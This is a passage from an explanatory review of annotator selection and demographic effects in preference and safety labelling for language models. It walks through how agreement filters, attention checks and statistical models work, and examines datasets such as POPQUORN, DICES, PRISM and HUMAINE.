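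The reward model will change too. With everyone included, the score gap that fits the labels is 0.85 in favour of X. Once every label favours X, no finite gap fits them exactly, and training will keep widening the gap until something else stops it. If the researchers prefer Y and hire people who agree with them, they will remove the majority instead.

It is hard to tell whether an excluded annotator was careless or really judged the outputs differently. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* started with six annotators and excluded one who agreed with the others 49% of the time, while the other five agreed with one another 56% of the time. The excluded annotator may have been careless, but someone in any group of six will have the lowest agreement, and a gap of seven percentage points on 120 pairs is weak evidence of bad work.

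Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, trained models to write in the style of particular Reddit communities and hired people on Prolific to judge the results. The annotators predicted which response would get more upvotes in a community. Because this is partly a question of fact, the researchers had a better reason to look for agreement than if they had asked for personal preferences. Each community had at least three annotators, and where there were more, the researchers kept the three who agreed most. Fleiss's kappa for the final labels was 0.36.

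Because the researchers chose the annotators by agreement, that figure probably overstates how well the full group agreed. If five people click at random on 30 pairs, the three who agree most will typically match about 57% of the time instead of 50%. Agreement is also poor evidence that people know a community. Only 58% of the annotators used the community they were judging at least occasionally, and three outsiders with the same stereotype of conservatives would agree perfectly. Kumar and colleagues could have tested this knowledge more directly by keeping the annotators who best predicted the vote counts on real comments in their dataset. They acknowledge that, because agreement was low, the annotators are an uncertain guide to what a community wants.

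According to Coyne, whether agreement is a sensible test depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the developer, as at OpenAI, where the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, the developer can reasonably drop people who diverge. Agreement is also a fair test when annotators are reporting facts. It is the wrong test when they are supposed to show what a population prefers, or when they have a say in how a model behaves because they represent the public, since removing people for thinking differently defeats the purpose of asking them.

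### Removing carelessness without removing dissent

Some filtering is still necessary, because random clicks make every real preference look weaker in the data. Anthropic's researchers chose not to filter by agreement in a 2022 project, which Coyne contrasts with InstructGPT, but they still banned a few people whose work was very poor.

A low agreement threshold can screen out people who click at random when most pairs have a clear answer. Suppose careful annotators all agree on 80% of pairs and split 70 to 30 on the rest. On average, someone in the majority will match a random careful annotator 94% of the time, someone in the minority 86%, and someone clicking at random 50%. With 20 comparisons per person, dropping anyone with fewer than 14 matches removes about 94% of the random clickers and fewer than 2% of the minority. Requiring 18 matches removes more than half of the minority, compared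 with 11% of the majority. Raising the threshold from 14 to 18 therefore mostly removes careful annotators in the minority, because the lower threshold already excludes nearly all the random clickers.

Tests are safer when taste has no bearing on the answer. For example, Hosking and colleagues used responses to the wrong prompt, which people should reject whether they like warm answers or brief ones. Another option is to show the same response twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this in a study where people rated the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5. Participants gave the maximum score in 46 of 48 checks and never went below 4. In a preference study, the right answer would be a tie.

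The same study repeated some pairs after a long delay with the responses in reverse order, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Reversing the order catches people who always click on the left without penalizing those with unusual but stable preferences. But researchers shouldn't demand perfect repetition, because a rule requiring five matches out of five would reject about 85% of honest annotators if they repeat their choices 68% of the time. Pairs in which the annotator first rated one response "much better" make a fairer test, because people change their minds about close pairs.

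Tamber and colleagues checked annotators' reasons rather than their verdicts. Annotators had to explain each choice in at least 12 words. The researchers then used a language model to flag explanations that were vague, contradicted the annotator's own labels or mentioned things that weren't in the messages. They instructed it not to judge which message was better. They reviewed annotators with many flags by hand and deleted all the work of those they confirmed as poor. This method allows minority views that annotators can defend, but it favours people who write well, and an annotator could use a chatbot to write a convincing reason for a random choice.

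A researcher can also use these tests to audit a filter based on agreement. Before deleting the labels of the people who agreed least, the researcher can check how they did on obvious and repeated pairs. If they did as well as everyone else, there is no good reason to call their labels noise.

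## How demographic effects are measured, and what ratings of offence and safety show

Researchers who want to keep minority views in their labels often recruit a mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups, but this works only to the extent that people's judgements vary with those traits. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from ratings of single texts, such as how offensive a comment is or whether a chatbot's reply is safe.

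### Three measures of a demographic effect

A demographic effect is a difference between groups of annotators, such as older and younger people, in how they label the same items. The trait that defines the groups need not be the cause. If older annotators find a Reddit comment more offensive, the reason could be their age, the norms they grew up with, or that they use Reddit less.

Suppose 2,000 younger and 2,000 older annotators judge the same chatbot reply, and 40% of the younger group and 46% of the older group call it unsafe. The difference in group averages is six percentage points. With this many people, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 tries, so the difference is statistically significant.

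The share of variance explained is the fraction of the total variation in labels that comes from differences between group averages. Here it is about 0.4%, because nearly all the variation is among people in the same age group.

The gain in prediction is how much more accurately a researcher can guess a person's label after learning their group. In this example the gain is zero, because most people in both age groups called the reply safe. "Safe" is therefore the best guess for everyone, and it is right 57% of the time whether or not the researcher knows a person's age.

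The right measure depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many users would object to a reply needs the group averages. If it wants its chatbot to adapt to each user, it needs demographic details that improve its predictions, and asking these users their age would not do that.

The share of variance explained by group membership also depends on the size of the group. Suppose one group rates comments 0.4 points higher than everyone else on a five-point scale, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.1. If the group makes up half the sample, membership explains 3.2% of the variance. If it makes up 13%, membership explains only 1.5%, although the difference in ratings is still 0.4 points. A low share is therefore weak evidence that a small group rates comments the same way as everyone else.

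### Separating items, groups and people

To estimate a demographic effect from many items at once, researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model:

label = item + group + annotator + noise

Suppose a comment has an average offensiveness rating of 2.0. One group tends to rate comments 0.2 higher than average, and one of its members tends to rate them 0.5 lower than the rest of the group. The model predicts a rating of 1.7 from this person. If they give a 2, the remaining 0.3 is noise, which covers anything from a slip of the mouse to a personal reaction to that comment.

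The researcher sees only the rating of 2, but can estimate the other parts because several people rate each comment and each person rates several comments. The model is called "mixed" because it treats group differences as fixed quantities and treats comments and annotators as random draws from larger populations.

Leaving the annotator term out of a model can make a result look too certain. If ten older and ten younger people rate 50 comments each, the 1,000 labels come from only 20 people. Two unusually harsh people in the older group could give 100 high ratings between them, and a model without an annotator term would count those as 100 independent pieces of evidence about age.

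The effects of traits that occur together are also hard to separate. Separating age from ethnicity requires people who differ in one but not the other. If everyone over 60 in the sample is White, the analysis cannot show which trait explains their ratings. The effect of one trait can also depend on another. A statistical model with separate terms for sex and ethnicity but no interaction term assumes that the gap between women and men is the same in every ethnic group, which can hide gaps that run in opposite directions.

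### Which traits mattered in POPQUORN

Pei and Jurgens drew the earlier comparison of graduates and non-graduates from POPQUORN, their dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. The table gives the main differences between other groups in how they rated Reddit comments and emails and in how well they found answers in a text, with the remaining traits held constant.

| Comparison | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Finding answers (0 to 1) | Politeness (1 to 5) |
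|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.02, not significant | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Hispanic and Asian annotators | −0.41 | −0.15 | +0.06, not significant |
| White and Asian annotators | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Ages 50–54 and 18–25 | −0.14 | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| Ages 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | 0.00, not significant | +0.25 |

Ethnicity and age mattered in all three tasks, while women and men gave very similar ratings. Pei and Jurgens suggest that people over 60 found the comments more offensive partly because they are less used to the language of Reddit. This is plausible, but the difference in ratings from the youngest annotators is zero at ages 54 to 59, 0.31 at 60 to 64, and 0.12 above 65. Attitudes to swearing are unlikely to change sharply at 60 and then partly change back at 65, so a few individuals may account for much of the peak.

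The model can't rule this out because it has no annotator term, even though each person rated about 50 comments or emails. If personal habits account for a tenth of the variation left after accounting for the items, the margins of error on these two tasks should be roughly 2.4 times as wide as the published ones. The higher offence ratings from annotators aged 60 to 64 would still be statistically significant. So would the gap between Black and Asian annotators in politeness ratings, but not the gap between them in offensiveness ratings.

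Black annotators gave higher ratings for both offensiveness and politeness, which greater sensitivity to rudeness would not easily explain. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, calculated group averages from the same two tasks and from a third in which people rated how intimate tweets were. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' average ratings were above the overall average by 0.052 for offensiveness, 0.028 for politeness and 0.048 for intimacy. Part of the difference may therefore come from a habit of choosing higher numbers. Such a habit would distort ratings of single responses but largely cancel out when someone chooses between two.

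Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the original labels for the same Reddit comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and they concluded that the original labels probably came mostly from White people. But a sample matched to the US population has far more White annotators, so their average for each comment is less noisy. The average for Black annotators was probably often just one person's rating, which would lower the correlation even if both groups held the same views.

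Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variance such traits explain. In POPQUORN, the traits explained 2.9% of the variance in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings. The text accounted for about 29% and 44% respectively, which leaves more than half the variation in each task unexplained. Hu and Collier left out the annotator term after finding that including one hardly changed the estimated group effects.

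Across ten sets of labels, annotators' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The highest figure came from ratings of toxic comments, where the data included annotators' attitudes and behaviour as well as basic demographics. A similarly broad set of traits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

### The safety of chatbot conversations

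Google researchers built a second influential dataset, DICES, to study disagreement about safety (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the more balanced of its two parts, 123 American annotators each judged all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of unsafe.

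The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label throughout. The remaining 104 called conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33%. In-house safety experts disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of conversations, mostly because the experts called a conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The gap has no demographic explanation in the data. The experts also write the guidelines for such work, and they may apply a different standard.

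*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 25 White annotators, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. The history of racist violence in the US offers an obvious explanation. But with groups this small, chance could produce a gap of that size in a few of the 350 conversations, so the example is weaker statistical evidence than it looks.

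Homan and colleagues then analysed both parts of DICES together, including a set of 990 conversations judged by people in the US and India. Their model accounted for differences between annotators and between conversations. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but they did in combination. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men in the same groups, while East Asian women reported fewer. A single average for women would have hidden this. However, these combined groups were small. The researchers also report distinctive patterns for Indigenous annotators, but the sample included only ten.

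Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the main text, older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, they gave fewer "unsafe" ratings.

The model accounted for 58.8% of the variation before the researchers added any traits, and for 60.4% after they added traits and the phase of data collection. The annotator term already absorbs everything stable about a person, including any effect of their ethnicity or age, so the small increase doesn't show that traits were unimportant. Without the annotator and conversation terms, traits and phase accounted for 28.1%, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of demographics, because the phases used partly different conversations and produced the largest differences in the study.

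People within each group also disagreed, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino annotators had the highest agreement by a standard measure of reliability, while White annotators most often picked the same answer as the rest of their group.

### Knowing the traits or knowing the person

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographic traits help predict how an individual annotator will label a text. They combined DICES, POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness, and separate ratings of intimacy and sentiment into a set of 147,297 labels from 2,614 American annotators. They trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, to predict each label.

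One version of the model received only the text. Another also received the annotator's gender, age, race and education, and a third received an identification number unique to each annotator. The number contains no information about the annotator's background, so the model can use it only by learning how that person labelled other texts.

Demographic traits slightly improved the model's predictions of how known annotators would label new texts. Annotators' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding traits to the numbers made little difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

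The small gain for known annotators was misleading because it came mainly from people with a combination of traits that nobody else had. The politeness data included 24 White women aged 60 to 69 with a college degree, but only one Asian man aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, so those four traits identified him uniquely. Traits brought no consistent gain for people who shared their combination with many others.

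This is good evidence against using these four traits to predict an unfamiliar person's labels, but weaker evidence that groups don't differ on average. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the exact point on the scale, and a group difference of 0.2 points will rarely change the most likely answer. The model was also trained on few people, with 354 annotators for politeness and 183 for offensiveness. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 study by other researchers that found the opposite, with traits improving predictions and annotators' identities making them worse.

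Recording more about each person can help. In *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025), 291 British annotators on Prolific rated their emotional reactions to about 50 news posts each. The researchers recorded 47 characteristics of each annotator, including politics, personality, news habits and trust in the media. They then analysed how emotionally aroused people felt after reading each post, on a scale from 1 to 7.

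| What the model knew | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The post | 13.1% |
| The post and 47 characteristics of the annotator | 28.6% |
| The post and who the annotator was | 31.7% |

The characteristics captured most of what the annotator's identity could explain. This seems to contradict Orlikowski and colleagues, but 47 characteristics describe a person far better than their four, and some of the 47 measured emotional reactivity, which is close to what people were rating. The result probably also overstates how much the characteristics explain. With only 291 people, 47 random numbers per person would account for about a sixth of the differences between them by chance. The researchers had also picked the emotional rating on which annotators agreed least, which left more room for personal differences.

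Even after taking the annotator's identity into account, more than two-thirds of the variance remained unexplained. Some of it will be noise, because people often contradict their own earlier judgements. The rest may be reactions to particular posts, such as a parent's response to a story about a school, which neither the annotator's general tendency nor a list of their traits would capture.

### Asking a model to answer for a group

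Some researchers try to avoid recruiting a varied group by prompting a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a degree. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) found in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* that GPT-4o and Claude changed their ratings of POPQUORN texts noticeably when the prompt mentioned gender, race or age, but these changes could still reflect stereotypes.

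Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 openly available models and 43,402 human judgements of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They had each model rate texts with and without a demographic profile, then compared its ratings with those of real annotators from the group in the profile. The table shows how far each group's average rating was from the average for all annotators, and how much the profile changed the ratings of models trained to follow instructions. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.05 equals 0.2 points on the original five-point scale.

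| Group and task | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Black annotators, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models' ratings overstated how much more offensive Black annotators found the comments, and showed a difference for women that barely appears in the real ratings. For politeness, the models' ratings shifted in the wrong direction for Asian annotators. For offensiveness, giving the models a Black annotator's profile made their ratings match Black annotators' ratings less closely than giving them no profile.

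The researchers compared the full spread of ratings because averages can hide disagreement within a group. In one example, four men rated a comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the men nearly agree, while the women's ratings run from one end of the scale to the other. A model trained only on the average would not learn that one woman found the comment very offensive and two didn't find it offensive at all. Four people per group are too few to draw conclusions about men and women in general.

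### Recruiting people for their experience

A trait may also matter less than expected because annotators don't think about the relevant part of their lives while labelling. Munir and colleagues investigated this in their hate-speech experiment, recruiting half the annotators for their relevant personal experience. They wrote 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion, and gender or sexuality, and each annotator rated ten from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful".

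Before labelling, 60 of the annotators read a short story about a related dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked them about their own lives. A language model turned each conversation into a first-person account that the annotator could reread while working. The other 44 labelled the posts without this preparation.

Annotators recruited for their relevant experience found the posts more personally relevant, but their harm ratings did not detectably differ (p = 0.61). The conversation raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on the five-point scale, and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%. Annotators also disagreed more, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from an already very low 0.111 to 0.066.

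The average rating of the gender posts barely changed, but the ratings became more spread out. Anyone who compared only averages would have concluded that the conversation had no effect on these ratings.

In a sample of 24 annotators, those who had talked to the chatbot drew on their own background or knowledge in 51% of their written explanations, compared with 21% for those who had not. Even people recruited for lacking the relevant experience often drew on some other part of their lives, such as their class or where they grew up. Munir and colleagues argue that a person's social position works more like a state that a task can activate than a fixed attribute.

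The experiment doesn't yet support that interpretation. Comparing two groups of 52 people would miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation more than half the time, so the filter may have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. The conversation may also have led people to think the researchers expected them to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that such pressure should have made annotators agree more, which is a fair point about the gender posts. For the religious posts, however, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in the spread, as would be expected if people had picked up a hint. The researchers also chose posts that people with different backgrounds would probably read differently, so ordinary posts should show smaller effects.

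### How far the two positions fit together

Pei and Jurgens hold that annotators are not interchangeable, and that labels from one group can be mistaken for everyone's view. Orlikowski and colleagues emphasise that people with the same traits label differently, and that a person's past labels predict their judgements much better than their demographics do. Much of the evidence fits both positions, because demographic differences that hardly help to predict a single label can still have a large effect on an average.

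Suppose two groups differ by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and individual ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.1. The average of five people's ratings has a standard error of about 0.49, so it depends much more on which five people take part than on their group. With 500 people, the standard error falls to 0.05, and the group difference is four times as large. Hiring more people from one group averages out their individual differences but leaves the group's shared tendency in the labels. Reward models learn from thousands of labels, so these tendencies affect them more than any single comparison suggests.

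A small difference between groups can also reverse a majority vote. If 47% of one group and 53% of another call a reply unsafe, group membership explains less than 0.4% of the variance, yet the majority vote in a large sample would depend on which group the researcher recruited. The same difference far from 50% would not change the vote. The mix of annotators has to change a lot to move an average rating. If one group's members rate texts 0.2 points higher than everyone else, doubling the group's share from 13% to 26% would raise the overall average by less than 0.03 points.

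The data are less informative about traits that researchers seldom record. POPQUORN and the combined dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues used have no information on annotators' politics, which may matter more than age or sex for some texts. Overall results from these datasets also average over many items unrelated to anyone's identity. Orlikowski and colleagues note that demographic effects seem strongest when the content concerns the group itself, as when gay annotators judge homophobic comments. A study that mixes ten such comments with 990 ordinary ones could find almost no overall effect even if the effect on those ten were large.

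Finding those differences takes more annotators per item than most projects use. With about 24 people in each group, as in the lynching example, a researcher can reliably detect only gaps of around 40 percentage points or more on a single item. With 200 in each group, the researcher can detect gaps of about 14 points.

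## Do groups prefer different model responses?

People who rate a single comment differently may still choose the same response from a pair. Two large studies on Prolific compared which model responses different groups preferred. In both, annotators talked to language models about topics they chose. This made the conversations realistic, but the groups were not judging the same responses, so neither study isolates a demographic effect.

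### Who raised which topics in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking annotators born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023. They used census-matched samples in the UK and the US and ran 33 separate studies in other countries, but the overall sample still skewed towards White, Western and educated people. Some of the annotators later returned for PRISM-X.

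The researchers asked each annotator to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The annotator rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that annotators wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations.

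In their first analysis, Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving out the 30% that fitted none. They estimated how well gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted a person's topics, controlling for the type of conversation. 11% of the estimates were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and Black annotators raised climate change less often than White annotators. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

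Still, the groups' interests overlapped heavily. Kirk and colleagues also looked at small clusters of very similar messages, and in 84% of them the writers were at least as mixed as a random draw would have been. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people wrote messages in a cluster about whether God exists. Individuals disagreed about the answers even within such clusters, but fourteen people are too few to show whether religious people differ from non-religious ones.

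### How the rankings moved

In their second analysis, the researchers ranked the 21 models by how often each one beat the others. They used ratings from 1,246 annotators who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among annotators in the US, a small Llama model was seven places lower among those in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa.

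The subject of the conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Refusals may partly explain this, since annotators gave them clearly lower scores.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the effect of group from the effect of topic. In their example, men might ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 might be weak on that subject. More realistically, if PaLM 2 refused more questions about abortion than its rivals did, it would rank lower among Americans because they ask about abortion more. Having every participant hold two conversations on controversial topics doesn't solve this, because people from different countries choose different topics.

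The regional shifts are also based on few people. In random samples of 100 annotators, noise made the order of the ten best models uncertain. A move of seven places in one region could therefore reflect different tastes, different questions or an unusual sample.

### HUMAINE: age, ethnicity and politics

HUMAINE is much larger. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 annotators in the US and UK to compare 28 models. The annotators filled 22 strata (groups with their own recruitment targets): three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. One person could count towards several strata.

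Each annotator chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked an overall winner or called a tie, then did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style. Each conversation produced five judgements, so the 119,890 judgements came from about 24,000 conversations. That is roughly one per person, so a few unusual annotators can't dominate the results.

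To separate age from ethnicity and politics, the researchers used an additive statistical model:

strength with this annotator = overall skill + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

The division by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. If g is the gap in strength between models A and B, and t reflects how readily people call ties, then

P(A wins) = exp(g) / (exp(g) + exp(−g) + t)

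P(tie) = t / (exp(g) + exp(−g) + t)

Suppose models A and B are equally strong on average and 10% of comparisons end in a tie, so each wins 45% of the time. If one age group's adjustments give A an advantage of 0.1, A wins 49.5% of that group's comparisons and B wins 40.5%.

The hierarchical statistical model estimates from the data how much groups vary by age, ethnicity and politics, and pulls poorly supported adjustments towards zero. This keeps a few odd results in a small group from producing a very different ranking. The researchers then weighted the results to match the US and UK populations.

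Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues then measured how many places each model's rank in a group differed from its overall rank, in either direction. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

The rank of Mistral's Magistral Medium varied a lot with age. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people and ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

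Older annotators also called more ties, finding no overall winner in 12.5% of conversations among people aged 55 and over, compared with 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34. With at least 3,600 comparisons in each age band, a gap this large would very rarely arise by chance. Its practical effect is small, since a developer who discards ties would keep about 90 of every 100 comparisons from the youngest group and about 88 from the oldest.

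Petrova and colleagues conclude that, of the three traits, age is the main source of differences in preference. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to samples selected by demographics and so has an interest in showing that demographics matter. The researchers have released their data, so others can check the analysis.

### When a topic looks like a taste

The rankings would differ by age even if age had no effect on taste. Suppose all annotators prefer model M to model N on 60% of health questions and 40% of coding questions. Older annotators ask about health 80% of the time and coding 20%, so they choose M in 56% of their conversations. Younger annotators ask about health 30% of the time and coding 70%, so they choose M in 46%. M beats N among older annotators and loses among younger ones, even though both groups would be equally likely to pick M on the same question.

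Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell models apart on task performance. Ties on task performance rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if older people asked more questions that both models answered correctly.

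The statistical model doesn't correct for this, because it adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics but not for the subject of the conversation. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to sort the conversations by task and subject. Across the whole sample, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sport and technology. The researchers used these categories to describe the data, not to compare age groups on the same subject, and they acknowledge that they didn't control how complex the tasks were.

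Comparing groups on the same subject would help but might not be enough. One person asking about health may want to know about blood pressure tablets and another about protein shakes, and their follow-up questions will make the conversations differ more. A better test would have younger annotators judge responses to questions that older people had written, and the reverse. In the example, younger annotators would choose M 56% of the time on the older group's questions, which would show that the topic explained the gap. If they still chose M only 46% of the time, the annotators themselves would explain it.

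How much this matters depends on how the results will be used. HUMAINE is well suited to a company choosing a chatbot for customers over 55, because it measures which models people that age prefer when they ask their own questions. It can't show whether older people would choose differently on a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, which is what someone recruiting annotators to judge those prompts needs to know.

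### Ranks that move by chance

Ranks also exaggerate small differences when models perform similarly. Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Chance will reorder such models in every group, and an average that ignores the direction of each rank change counts all this reordering as disagreement.

Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. With 2,200 comparisons and 28 models, a model appears in about 157 on average, so its win rate has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way. If the models' true win rates were evenly spread from 35% to 65%, neighbours would be 1.1 points apart, and an eight-point error could move a model about seven places in the ranking. The hierarchical model reduces this noise by combining information across groups, but can't remove it.

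Chance probably doesn't explain the whole age result, though. The strata were roughly similar in size, so noise alone should have moved the rankings about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age. The shift for age was about twice as large, which suggests that the age groups differed in their tastes or in the questions they asked.

Models next to each other in the ranking are 1.1 percentage points apart in win rate, so a move of 2.8 places corresponds to about three points. Rankings can therefore "shift substantially" even if older and younger people choose the same response in nearly all comparisons.

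### Everyday prompts in five countries

Using a fixed set of prompts keeps groups' choices of topic from affecting the comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a Meta survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to represent the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking or with choosing a present for a niece.

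Every prompt came with four responses. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced between them, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Most of the scales ran either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. On the traditional-to-secular scale, a traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, and a person's average score was their position on the scale.

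These two scales come from the World Values Survey, where they separate countries well, but they hardly did so in the chatbot survey. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the overall patterns were very similar across countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too ordinary to bring out national differences, unlike the original survey's questions about God, abortion and national pride.

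The similarity between countries is convincing because each sample had 3,000 people, but the variation between individuals is less certain. About 70% of the prompts used these two scales, so each person saw roughly seven prompts per scale. The main analysis left out choices of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so an American's position on each scale is the average of about three choices. If everyone had picked at random among the other three responses, these averages would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

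Leaving out the default answer also hides the clearest national difference in the study. People chose it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The samples are far too large for chance to explain the 26-point gap between the US and India. Indians may have liked the default style less, but translation could also be a cause, since the researchers wrote everything in English first and half of the Indian sample read it in Hindi. People in different countries agreed about values in everyday answers but differed in how appealing they found the default answer.

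Meta's researchers also built the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. They recruited through a data-labelling platform and paid $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can compare people's judgements of identical responses, which PRISM and HUMAINE mostly don't allow. Ten people are too few to compare groups on a single prompt, but even a small consistent difference should show across thousands of prompts.

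Annotators also wrote their own prompts about matters important to them. *PLURAL* (2026), a project on differences in values between countries, used only these prompts when it trained comparison models on Community Alignment, on the grounds that the others might not contain clear signals about values. That is sensible for its purpose, but it brings back the problem that people in different countries ask different questions.

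### Gender-related responses in the US and Germany

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a more divisive subject, gender, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany on Prolific. All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The researchers used a model without safety training to write the responses, sometimes telling it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Annotators rated single responses instead of choosing between them, so the results are only indirect evidence of which response each group would pick.

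Each annotator rated five responses, drawn at random from the same pool of 1,761, on five qualities. Everyone the researchers recruited had an approval rate above 95%, but they removed about a quarter of them for failing attention checks, rushing or giving uniform answers.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, which are the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't. The table converts their results into shares, assuming 40% of the comparison group agreed.

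| Group | Quality of the response | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 40% of the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black, compared with White annotators | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
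| Black, compared with White annotators | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 51% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

These seven were the only significant results among 70 comparisons. All had p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so most of the seven are probably real.

The differences are moderate and depend on the question. Men and women disagreed about toxicity and bias, but not detectably about helpfulness. Black annotators gave higher ratings for emotional awareness and sensitivity, but not clearly for the other three qualities. This makes it unlikely that they simply chose higher numbers for every quality, which was a possible explanation for some of the POPQUORN results.

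Age affected only helpfulness ratings, and only in one age band. People over 60 rated helpfulness about the same as the youngest group, but there were only 46 of them, so the study could have missed a fairly large drop. Unlike HUMAINE, the study found little evidence that preferences change steadily with age.

Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between German and American annotators' ratings on any of the five qualities after accounting for sex, age, politics and ethnicity. Both countries are wealthy and Western, so we can infer little from this result about how annotators in Nigeria or Indonesia would judge the same responses.

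### Signs of taste in a person's other choices

If older and younger people wanted very different responses, an annotator's earlier choices should help predict their later ones, because their age stays the same between conversations. Researchers can check for this without knowing anyone's age.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM dataset to test whether information about a person, such as their stated priorities and their other conversations, helps predict which responses they choose. They compared only responses to the same opening message, which removes differences in topic. The personal information improved prediction by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone liked improved it by 1.11 points.

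Annotators differed consistently in some respects, most of all in how much they valued length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings. But the typical annotator held only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's preferences well.

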